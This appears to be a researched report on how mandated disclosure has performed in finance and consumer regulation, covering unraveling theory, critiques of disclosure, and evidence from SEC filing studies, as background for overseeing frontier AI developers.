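# Mandated disclosure in finance, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals: how it performed and what it offers for overseeing frontier AI developers

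## What is mandated disclosure, and how is it supposed to work?

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to another party, such as the public or an authority. For example, listed companies must publish audited accounts, and food manufacturers must print calorie and fat content on the packet. The duty doesn't restrict what is being reported, so a company may lose money, and a food may be high in saturated fat, as long as the firm discloses it. By contrast, a safety standard requires a firm to change something, and a pollution tax charges it for polluting. Firms choose their own response to a disclosure law, which makes the result harder to predict, as Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Political Economy of Transparency*.

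In the United States, mandated disclosure goes back to the Food and Drug Act of 1906, which Congress passed after journalists described filthy meatpacking plants, and to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which followed the stock market crash of 1929. It has since become routine. *Targeting Transparency*, by Weil, Graham and Fung, describes it as a tool that governments increasingly use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. According to The American Prospect, the three scholars counted 133 public disclosure policies that the federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005.

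The duty takes three forms. Publication makes the information public. In 1997, for example, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. In confidential reporting, a firm gives the information to a regulator or a body of its peers, but not to the public. A bank opens its loan files to government examiners, for example, and neither side may publish the examiners' report. In registration, a firm records a plan before anyone knows the results. A drug company registers the design of a clinical trial and the outcome it intends to measure, so that readers can later check whether it reported that outcome or replaced it with a more favorable one.

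### Why a law may be needed

Firms know things about their products that outsiders do not, and they often have reasons to withhold them. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors uncover some of this information, but they cannot compel firms to disclose it. Fung and colleagues argue that only a government can compel disclosure and make every firm report the same measure in the same format at the same time. They add that a legislature's requirement has a democratic legitimacy that a campaign group's demand lacks.

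Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use highly capable models inside the company, where few others can see what the models do. This is partly why outsiders know less than developers do, although laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to require reports on internal use.

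There is a credible argument that disclosure laws are unnecessary because firms have reason to disclose voluntarily. Suppose five firms sell products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers who cannot tell them apart and therefore pay the average, 60. Each firm can prove its product's worth at no cost. The best firm does so because it gains 40. The average among the silent firms then drops to 50, so the firm worth 80 also gains by disclosing, and the average drops to 40. The firm worth 60 discloses next, then the firm worth 40. Only the worst firm stays silent, so buyers can infer what its product is worth. Economists call this process unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the theory, credits the general result to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. If unraveling happened in every market, a mandate would add paperwork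 without telling buyers anything new.

It depends on many assumptions, though. Dranove and Jin list eight, including that quality has a single dimension, that firms fully know their own quality, that disclosure is free, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing.

First, disclosure can cost a firm more than it gains. If proof costs 15 in the example above, the best three firms still disclose. The firm worth 40 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 25, less than the 30 that buyers pay when a firm discloses nothing. The firm worth 20 stays silent too. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the harm from showing a competitor how something works.

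Firms may still disclose when disclosure is costly, however. With the same numbers, if buyers began by assuming that any silent firm was worth 20, the firm worth 40 would disclose, since that would leave it with 25 rather than 20. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show more generally that full disclosure can occur despite positive costs, especially where very bad outcomes are common. In their model, the cost varies between firms and only the firm itself knows its cost; a firm with no information to give has an infinite cost. When they fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that many firms volunteered bad news, which the classic models without such hidden variation rule out. Silence is therefore hard for outsiders to interpret. A silent firm may have bad news, a valuable secret or no test result at all, and it cannot easily prove that it has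 no result.

Verification matters just as much, because if nobody can check claims, the firm worth 20 will claim to be worth 100, and good firms won't be able to stand out.

Buyers may also fail to treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and could reveal or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least until they had repeated feedback on their guesses, and senders' beliefs about this were accurate on average. In such a market, bad firms stay silent because they benefit from it. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may similarly go on believing their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes a score.

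Harm to third parties is a different kind of problem, and probably the largest one for safety regulation. When someone buys a plastic chair, the people who breathe the factory's fumes are not part of the sale, so the factory loses nothing by staying silent about the fumes, however alert the buyer is. A related problem arises when the bad news concerns a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes. Even the maker of a less harmful brand had little wish to discuss long-term harm, because doing so would reduce demand for all brands.

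Voluntary disclosure can also decline after early growth. In 2012, six internet and telecommunications companies published reports on government demands for data and content removal. The total rose to more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021, but new voluntary reporting from the major platforms then declined steeply (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*).

Mandates do not always help, however. In *Forcing Firms to Talk*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2000) modelled disclosure that is costly to the firm but valuable to both the firm and society. They found that voluntary disclosure was often inefficient, but that requiring a minimum level of precision only sometimes improved matters. If cost is the only reason firms stay silent, a mandate produces more disclosure than is worthwhile, according to a 1982 model by Boyan Jovanovic that Dranove and Jin discuss. Requiring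 firms to reveal every finding may also discourage them from investigating. For example, a drug company that must publish all its studies of side effects might run fewer of them.

### The action cycle

Mandated disclosure works only if people respond to the information. Fung and colleagues describe this process as an "action cycle" with six parts, which the Los Angeles restaurant grades illustrate. The county imposes the rule, and an inspector's findings become a letter in the restaurant's window. A passer-by notices the letter, understands it and weighs it against price and hunger, then eats somewhere else. The owner sees trade fall, connects the fall with the grade, and cleans the kitchen.

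The recipient is the person or body that the disclosure should inform, in this case the passer-by. Grades work well for passers-by, who see the letter when they are choosing and can walk next door. Fung and colleagues think that this fit with people's existing habits matters more than the amount of information. They contrast the grades with efforts to publish medical errors in hospitals. Surveys suggested that most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctor, family and friends. Many had little choice of hospital anyway, given where they lived and what their insurance covered.

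Recipients may also act on a disclosure in a way that does not advance the policy's goal. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. A shopper who uses the label to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has changed behaviour without lowering the risk the label was meant to reduce. Fung and colleagues would say that the law had an effect but was not effective, so evidence of changed behaviour is not enough to show a benefit.

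Where disclosures are too technical for most recipients, a specialist intermediary, such as an analyst, auditor or journalist, reads them and passes on a judgement. Securities analysts turn company filings into recommendations, and environmental groups have used pollution reports to rank factories. Intermediaries also make mistakes, which spread to the people who rely on them. When American factories began reporting their toxic releases in pounds, journalists widely treated weight as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". This gave managers a reason to cut the total weight of their releases, whether or not they cut the most poisonous chemicals.

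An intermediary may also have interests of its own. A company issuing bonds chooses and pays the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a motive to rate them generously. Dranove and Jin find that neither competition nor concern for reputation reliably prevents this. Competition can make it worse, because an issuer can shop around for the best rating.

Some made-up figures illustrate how a long chain of steps lowers the chance that disclosure works. Suppose a firm reports accurately with probability 0.9. If it does, the report reaches somebody who matters with probability 0.7, and that person understands it with probability 0.7. The probability that the person then acts is 0.5, and the probability that the firm notices and responds as the law intended is 0.6. The product of the five is 0.13, so the law works about one time in eight, even though each step succeeds at least half the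 time. A diligent intermediary might raise the probabilities of reception and understanding to 0.95 each, but the product would still be only 0.24 because the last two steps would be unchanged.

Disclosure regimes vary widely in how well they work. Fung and colleagues (2004) judged American corporate reporting highly effective. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) drew on eighteen policies and concluded that such measures are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider go further, arguing that mandated disclosure usually fails.

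### Change without readers

A firm may also change because it has to measure something and sign for it, even if nobody outside reads the report. A factory that must report its toxic releases has to work out what they are. An executive who must sign for the figure has a reason to ask how the staff arrived at it. Fung and colleagues note that a company's environmental, safety and financial officers can use a disclosure duty to win support for improvements they had long urged without success.

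They also report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the figures were first released to the public. But the managers presumably expected people to read the figures, so this is weak evidence that disclosure can change a company's behavior without any readers.

State laws of the 1990s offer a better test. Fourteen states required plants to review their production processes and to set goals and procedures for reducing risk, without dictating the goals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that plants under these laws cut their total pounds of toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Publicity alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since factories across the country already had to report releases to a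 public federal inventory. But the laws required planning as well as measurement, which is more than most disclosure duties require, so a rule that required only reporting might achieve less.

### What to ask of a disclosure regime

Four questions apply to every disclosure regime, whether it concerns a bank, a reactor, a drug or an AI model. The first is who receives the information, because that determines how much detail is useful. A diner needs a letter grade, while a bank examiner can work through the loan files.

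How well disclosure works also depends on what recipients can do with the information. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions in the ones they had. Mortgage data went to people with more leverage. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators considered them when deciding whether to approve mergers. Fung and colleagues rated this regime highly effective as well.

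Disclosed information needs checking, because a fall in reported pollution may mean either cleaner factories or worse reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on state pollution programmes, found that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Improving a disclosure regime can therefore make the reported figures look worse.

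Buyers punish a firm for staying silent only when they notice the silence and care about it, so the law has to penalize it when they don't. Lying is harder to catch than silence because a false report can look complete. Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, reported its quarterly earnings as the law required, but inflated them by keeping large expenses off its balance sheet.

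## Why do critics say mandated disclosure usually fails?

The best-known case against mandated disclosure is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010). The two American law professors collected several hundred disclosure statutes from California, Michigan and Illinois, surveyed the research on how such laws perform, and concluded that they chronically fail. They criticize laws that require a specialist to inform a layperson before a decision, as when a lender must explain a loan to a borrower or a surgeon must explain an operation to a patient. They argue that such laws work only if lawmakers, disclosers and recipients all do a difficult job well, which rarely happens.

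### Lawmakers, disclosers and recipients

Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap. They often act after what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story", such as a family losing its house to foreclosure. A disclosure law costs the treasury almost nothing, because the firm that seems to be at fault pays for it. The firm seldom resists much, because the alternative might be a stricter rule. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees, by 92 votes to none. When such a law disappoints, legislators tend to assume that it left something out, so they lengthen it. The lopsided vote shows only that disclosure is popular, though, which doesn't make it bad policy.

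Disclosers then have to work out what the law requires, which can be hard even when they are willing to comply. Under one common standard, a doctor must mention whatever a reasonable patient would think significant, so the doctor has to decide which of aspirin's side effects to mention, from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reactions. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics, counting aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. A college that encourages students to report crimes also ends up looking more dangerous than one that doesn't.

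Other disclosers comply in form only. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might harm care, and many described them as rewards for better care. European law requires every medicine packet to contain a leaflet listing all the adverse effects, but researchers found that 40% of the leaflets they examined did not include the likelihood of any of these effects. Penalties are usually light, because a bad disclosure seldom injures anyone enough to provoke a lawsuit.

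Most of the evidence concerns recipients, who often do not read what they get. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. But as Eric Orts argued in a 2015 debate on the book in The Regulatory Review, an online publication, a software licence is largely a contract that a company's lawyers write to protect it, rather than information that the government orders it to disclose. The browsing data are therefore strong evidence that people ignore long legal documents, but much weaker evidence that they ignore a calorie count on a menu.

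Some people read disclosures carefully and still do not understand them. Health maintenance organisations, a type of American insurer, may pay doctors in ways that reward them for providing less care. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a 2002 study in which Mark Hall and colleagues tried unusually hard to explain these incentives. They posted the information, then telephoned people to quiz them with simple questions and go over the material again. People's knowledge rose a great deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly. The result is one of the most damaging to mandated disclosure in the article, because few firms would ever try this hard.

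Better-informed people may not get better deals either. The Truth in Lending Act made borrowers more aware of the annual percentage rate, a standard yearly measure of what a loan costs. But Sherrill Shaffer studied a 1988 disclosure law for credit cards and found no measurable improvement in the interest rates cardholders paid.

Mandated disclosure may fail because many people would rather not make the decisions it is meant to inform. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) highlights its example of a study in which half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment.

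### Too long and too many

Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the problem of how much to disclose the "quantity question". Overload, one of its two parts, occurs when a single disclosure is too long. The warning that American police give suspects about their rights averages 96 words, and the psychologist Richard Rogers estimates that people can process fewer than 75. Shortening a disclosure also causes problems, because complicated decisions have many parts. The annual percentage rate helps a borrower compare two 30-year fixed-rate loans, but it is not enough to decide whether a cheaper loan with a penalty for early repayment is worth taking.

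Accumulation occurs when there are too many disclosures, even if each is short and clear. After the 2008 financial crisis, the new federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler mortgage form that did well in its experiments. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, points out that this is only one of at least 50 forms borrowers receive when they complete a mortgage. The stack can easily exceed 100 pages, which would take more than three hours to read at two minutes a page, and no single agency has the authority to cut it down. He compares attention to an overgrazed common pasture, because each lawmaker who adds a form uses up a little of the attention the other forms need and has no reason to consider that loss.

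Accumulation is the more original of the two ideas and probably the harder problem to fix. An agency can discover overload by testing its form on volunteers, but this won't reveal accumulation, because the volunteers have only one form to read.

### How disclosure can backfire

An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may give worse advice as a result. Imagine a painting worth £100 and an adviser who earns more when the buyer pays more. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests £110 and the buyer pays it. If the adviser discloses the conflict, the buyer takes £10 off whatever the adviser suggests. But the adviser expects this and suggests £130, so the buyer pays £120.

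In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked subjects to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. These advisers inflated their advice more when the guessers knew about the incentive, and the guessers didn't discount it enough. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate partly to offset the discount they expect, and partly because disclosure gives them a "moral license" to do so, since the other person has been warned. However, the advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect with the guessers, so a family doctor might behave better.

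Hospital report cards backfired in a different way. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon who distrusts the adjustment can protect his score by turning away the sickest patients. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a 2003 paper by David Dranove and colleagues, which found that providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, that costs rose, and that outcomes worsened, especially for sicker people. Other researchers reported that care improved after report cards, but death rates could also have fallen because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

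These findings don't fit well with the rest of the critique. Fewer than 1% of patients in one survey knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, yet surgeons changed whom they treated. Disclosure evidently had a strong effect on the surgeons being rated, even though the patients it was meant to inform ignored it.

Disclosure can also protect a firm in court. American courts may strike out an oppressive contract term if the firm hid it from the customer, but a signed disclosure form makes it harder to prove that the firm did so. Lauren Willis, in The Regulatory Review, therefore calls disclosure a fig leaf for not regulating. She would prefer that the law ban terms that catch customers off guard.

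### What counts as success?

The law professor Richard Craswell estimates that he agrees with roughly 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but he disagrees with its sweeping conclusion. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, objects that they never define success. A notice that improves the decisions of 14% of consumers could be worthwhile or wasteful, depending on what it costs and how much those consumers gain. He adds that they don't discuss a random sample of laws, and that they leave out some successes without really explaining why.

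Supporters of disclosure choose their cases too. Bubb notes that in *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil closely examined the effectiveness of eight policies and judged six moderately or highly effective, but he doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure policies work. Neither book is enough to estimate an overall success rate, so "usually fails" is better read as a judgement about consumer credit, medical consent and fine print, where there is the most evidence.

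Craswell also separates two aims a disclosure law may have. The "static" aim is to help buyers choose among the products already on sale, and the "dynamic" aim is to give sellers a reason to improve their products. Quizzing readers about what they remember fairly tests only the static aim.

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of dynamic success, but later work has been much less encouraging. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced grades, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that those grades seem to have worked. But Bubb describes a 2012 study by Daniel Ho that found no health benefit from similar schemes in San Diego and New York. Nearly every San Diego restaurant got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year had little correlation with its later scores.

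In 2019, Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the Los Angeles case and showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading had the same drop. The 20% figure no longer looks like evidence that the grades made anyone healthier, although grading may still have changed where people ate and how carefully kitchens prepared for inspections.

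Jin, writing in The Regulatory Review, gives better examples. One is a rule that made water utilities disclose contaminant levels. Large utilities cut their total violations by 30 to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57%, although customers could do little to change their water supply. Another is dialysis centres that received poor ratings from Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans. Their death rates later fell, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. Some of that fall may be chance, since a centre rated after an unusually bad year will tend to do better in the next. The water figures are stronger evidence, though American utilities generally take their own samples.

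Recipients may also respond to a disclosure without learning much from it. Bubb describes a study of Starbucks, where posting calorie counts cut the calories in the average purchase by 6%. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. The counts had apparently worked as a reminder. In *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply to their critics that people who order less from a labelled menu eat more between meals. Bubb worries that such labels steer people rather than inform them. He argues that if officials know what they want people to do, an ordinary rule is often more predictable.

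The two sides also disagree about fairness. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure helps the educated and well-off most, while everybody pays for it through higher prices. The underlying question is who should bear the loss when somebody decides badly. Sheff (2013), in *Disclosure as Distribution*, argues that any verdict on disclosure depends on how far people are responsible for their own ability to decide, and that cost-benefit analysis distracts from this. Someone who thinks borrowers should look after themselves will tolerate a confusing loan form that someone else would call a trap. Sheff adds that some supporters value disclosure as a way of showing respect. For them, the law has succeeded once the doctor has told the patient the risks, whatever the patient then does.

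### When the reader is an expert

The critique assumes the recipient is an amateur facing an unfamiliar choice. Analysts and regulators make the same kind of judgement every day, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. They also concede that disclosure can do some good where some recipients are sophisticated, as in securities markets, and that less sophisticated people may then benefit too.

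Intermediaries might therefore make useful many disclosures that ordinary people ignore. Ben-Shahar disagrees, arguing that reliable intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and do not need it. That is plausible for restaurants, which a critic can visit, but much less so for events inside a company, because outsiders cannot review a drug trial that the company never mentioned.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider say their argument does not cover reports to regulators. In The Regulatory Review, they explain that their book is about what the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes lenders tell borrowers, not what it makes banks report to itself. Government needs the reports from banks, they write, to regulate directly. This exempts much of what banks and nuclear operators disclose, but the exemption depends on the regulator having power to give orders. An agency that receives reports but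 cannot order anything is in a position more like the borrower's than a bank supervisor's.

The critics' arguments about lawmakers and disclosers apply almost as well when the recipient is an expert body. A legislature may require reports to an agency because that is cheaper and less contentious than giving the agency real powers. Firms still have reasons to comply in form only, and an expert can catch an evasive report only if she has something to check it against.

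Of the critics' arguments, the one about recipients changes most when disclosures go to experts. An engineer can understand a safety report that most people could not, but experts can still disagree about a disclosure or pay little attention to it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that research ethics boards, which decide what scientists must tell their human subjects, disagree enormously about the same study. Professional investors made little use of the disclosures on many of the securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

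### Three kinds of incapacity

When critics say that recipients "cannot use" a disclosure, they can mean that recipients do not understand it, lack the time or staff to deal with it, or lack the power to act on it. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

The patients whom Hall and colleagues telephoned had trouble understanding disclosures. Plainer language helps such people a little, and having an expert read for them may help more. Expert bodies have less trouble, at least when someone has already mastered the subject.

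Experts can lack time just as amateurs do. An agency with two engineers and 1,000 reports a year has about four hours of staff time for each report, which leaves little time to check whether it is true. Simplifying the reports could remove detail that the engineers need. The agency would benefit more from extra staff, or from a rule that requires fewer, better-chosen reports.

Disclosure can fail because people lack the power to act on what they learn. Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate this with an imaginary consumer, Chris, who spends a day reading every disclosure he meets. A tow truck takes his broken-down car to a repair shop, which phones him with a price. Chris understands the price and thinks it is too high, but he agrees because he can hardly tow the car somewhere else. A second repair shop or a law limiting what the first one can charge would help him, but a clearer quote would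 not.

Disclosure can work even when its intended readers have no power to act on it. The water utilities' customers could not switch suppliers, but the utilities improved anyway, presumably because managers worried about what regulators, voters or newspapers might do. It therefore matters whether anyone else who sees the information has the power those readers lack. When reports are confidential, only the regulator sees them, so an agency with enough engineers to read every report from an AI developer would still need authority over what the developer did next.

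## Did securities disclosure make companies and markets behave better?

Shareholders who dislike what a company reports can sell their shares, vote against its directors or sue it, so they have far more power than most recipients of mandated disclosure. The best evidence suggests shareholders gained when American law made companies report more. The evidence that companies became more honest is weaker, and few studies measure effects on people who own no shares.

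### What companies must file

The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares and bonds. Before offering them to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and main risks. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that runs the system, may ask for missing information but do not judge whether the securities are worth buying.

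The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to keep reporting while their securities trade. Each year a company files a Form 10-K, which includes accounts audited by an outside auditor. It also files a shorter Form 10-Q within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. An auditor reviews these quarterly accounts for signs that they need correcting, but gives no opinion on whether they are fair. Form 8-K covers specific events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, and is usually due within four business days. Companies must also tell shareholders about executive pay and board candidates before a vote, and insiders must report their own trades in the company's shares.

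The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. Congress added this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed, and set prison terms for officers who knowingly certify a false report.

The SEC can seek fines and ask a court to ban someone from running a listed company, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Investors can also sue. Under the 1933 Act, people who bought newly issued shares must prove that the registration statement was wrong or incomplete about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably think important. They need not prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suits over later reports are harder to win, because investors must show that the company lied or was reckless.

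Investors can recover money because of a lie in a company's 10-K even if they never read the filing. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let shareholders argue that they had relied on the market price, which reflected the company's false statements. Few other disclosure laws protect people who haven't read the disclosure.

### What the studies found

The first well-known test was *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), in which the economist George Stigler compared new shares that companies sold in the 1920s with those sold from 1949 to 1955, when registration was compulsory. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money in the first year relative to the market. Stigler concluded that registration had done little to improve the quality of new shares.

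The later shares did vary less in performance. Stigler thought the rules had probably kept some risky new companies out of the market. His critics Irwin Friend and Edward Herman saw the narrower spread as a benefit, and argued that his data, once corrected, showed that the later shares had also done better. Carol Simon's 1989 study of new issues likewise found that investors' forecasting errors shrank after the 1933 Act. Disclosure can help buyers tell good shares from bad ones without raising the average return, so Stigler's averages were a poor test of it. Comparing the 1920s with the 1950s also mixes the law's effect with everything else that changed in between.

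George Benston tried to avoid that problem in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973). About 62% of the companies he studied on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales before the 1934 Act. If investors badly needed the figures, the shares of the other companies should have responded more when the law forced those companies to publish. Benston found no measurable benefit. But the law also put new duties on the companies that already published their sales, so he had no unaffected group for comparison. If the law made investors trust the whole market more, both groups would have gained and his method would have missed the gain.

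A later change in the law offered a better comparison. The 1934 Act's full duties applied only to companies listed on an exchange. Companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers, were partly or wholly exempt, even if they were large. In 1962 the SEC took a random sample of over-the-counter companies and found that more than a quarter had published no financial report that year. When companies in the sample asked shareholders to vote for directors, 73% of the requests left out the candidates' names.

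In 1964 Congress extended the duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, a threshold that soon fell to 500. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, studied what happened to these companies' shares. No electronic price records existed, so they had old copies of the newspaper *Barron's* scanned and assembled weekly prices for 1,196 companies. About 240 of these had been exempt from all the duties and now had to meet them. Another 738 already filed accounts and only had to add information about votes and insiders' trades. Companies on the exchanges were the comparison group, since the law changed nothing for them.

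Greenstone and colleagues used an event study, which separates the effect of a piece of news from ordinary market movements. Suppose a share usually rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 2%, economists would expect the share to rise 3%. If it rises 5%, the extra 2% is the "abnormal return". They also adjusted for features such as company size and recent share performance.

They found an abnormal return of about 3.5% over the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that a company had begun to comply. The dates differed between companies, so a single piece of economic news is unlikely to explain the gain. Companies that already filed accounts gained just as much in those weeks, which suggests the information about directors and insiders mattered too.

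Congress debated and passed the law, and companies began to comply, between January 1963 and November 1965. Over that longer period, shares in companies that went from no duties to all of them gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in comparable listed companies. In the next 58 weeks, when there was almost no news about the law, they did no better than the comparison group's shares. The newly covered companies' sales and income also grew faster than those of listed companies between 1962 and 1966.

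The 3.5% gain over ten weeks is more reliable than the gain over the longer period. It hardly changes without the statistical adjustments, while the longer-period gain can no longer be distinguished from chance. Even the ten-week gain might partly reflect investors' relief that a particular company had chosen to comply, since some companies could avoid the law by staying small.

### What a share price can and cannot measure

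An event study measures how much investors expect to gain from a law, net of the company's compliance costs. That is a reasonable test of a law meant to protect investors. But as Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge, the same rise in share price can mean different things for everyone else.

Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain was a transfer from insiders. Suppose disclosure stops managers from spending $10 million of the company's money on a lavish office that is worth only $4 million to them. Shareholders gain $10 million, managers lose $4 million, and society is $6 million better off. If disclosure instead stops managers from paying themselves the $10 million in cash, the share price rises just as much, but the whole gain is a transfer from managers to shareholders.

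Event studies also miss any effect that investors expected, because the price will have moved before the event. They leave out companies that decide never to sell shares to the public. A share price reflects harm to outsiders only if the company is likely to pay for it, so a disclosure that made a factory safer for its neighbours at the owners' expense would look like a failure in an event study.

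The same duties worked out worse for very small companies. In 1999, companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for tiny stocks, had to start filing with the SEC or leave the service. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005) that a large share of the companies left and lost between 6% and 25% of their market value. The average company in the study was worth about $9 million, against about $280 million for those that took on all the duties in 1964. The cost of preparing accounts doesn't shrink in proportion to the company, so a duty that is worth its cost at a large company can make a small one leave the market. Some of the companies that left may also have had something to hide, in which case part of the fall in value came from investors suspecting this.

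Bushee and Leuz also found that the shares of companies that had been filing all along rose in value and became easier to trade, even though those companies had no new duties. They may have benefited because the market around them became more trustworthy, an effect that a comparison between companies can easily miss.

The case for regulation rests mostly on effects of this kind, since companies already have reason to volunteer information that helps only themselves. Leuz and Peter Wysocki warned in a 2016 review that researchers generally lack evidence on market-wide effects, which are even harder to identify than effects on individual companies. The 1964 study is good evidence that shareholders of mid-sized companies valued the duties, but nobody has a comparable estimate of what securities disclosure does for the whole economy.

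### Who reads the filings, and who catches fraud

Hardly anyone seems to read a typical filing when it comes out. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), counted requests on EDGAR, the SEC's online database, excluding those from automated programs. The average company's annual report drew 28.4 requests on the day of filing and the day after.

That figure leaves out large funds, which download filings automatically, and the many professionals who get them through data services. Much of the news also comes out before the formal report. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) cites research suggesting that companies' voluntary earnings announcements already help investors judge future performance.

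Disclosure can work in a stock market even if few people read it. If a few well-funded investors read a worrying report and sell, the price falls, and later buyers pay less even if they haven't read the report. Patients don't benefit in this way when a few other patients read a hospital's report card. This is probably the main reason disclosure works better for shares than for the mortgages and medical consent forms that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize.

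But professionals miss things as well. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Companies mostly repeat last year's wording, and when they change it, the news is usually bad. They tested a strategy of buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot. Its most successful version earned 1.88% a month more than the usual risk factors would predict. Share prices of the companies that had changed a lot barely moved when the reports came out, then fell over the following months.

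One of their examples is Baxter, a medical equipment company. Its annual report of February 2010 added wording about regulatory trouble with its infusion pumps. Investors paid little attention until that spring, when the Food and Drug Administration ordered a recall of about 200,000 pumps and the shares dropped. The reports evidently contained valuable information, and anyone could have found it by comparing two public documents. However, the 1.88% is the best of several results and doesn't account for trading costs. Comparing documents has become much easier since 2014, so investors may now catch such changes sooner.

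Deliberate lies are harder to find than changed wording. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry-specific regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC only 7%.

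The people who caught the most fraud therefore mostly had another source of information about the company. Rewards seemed to help. Employees who report that a company has cheated the government can claim part of the money the government recovers, which matters most in health care, where the government is a huge customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, against 14% elsewhere. Filings still played a part in many of these cases, because the law punishes false reports and an employee who knows the real sales figure can show that the published one is wrong.

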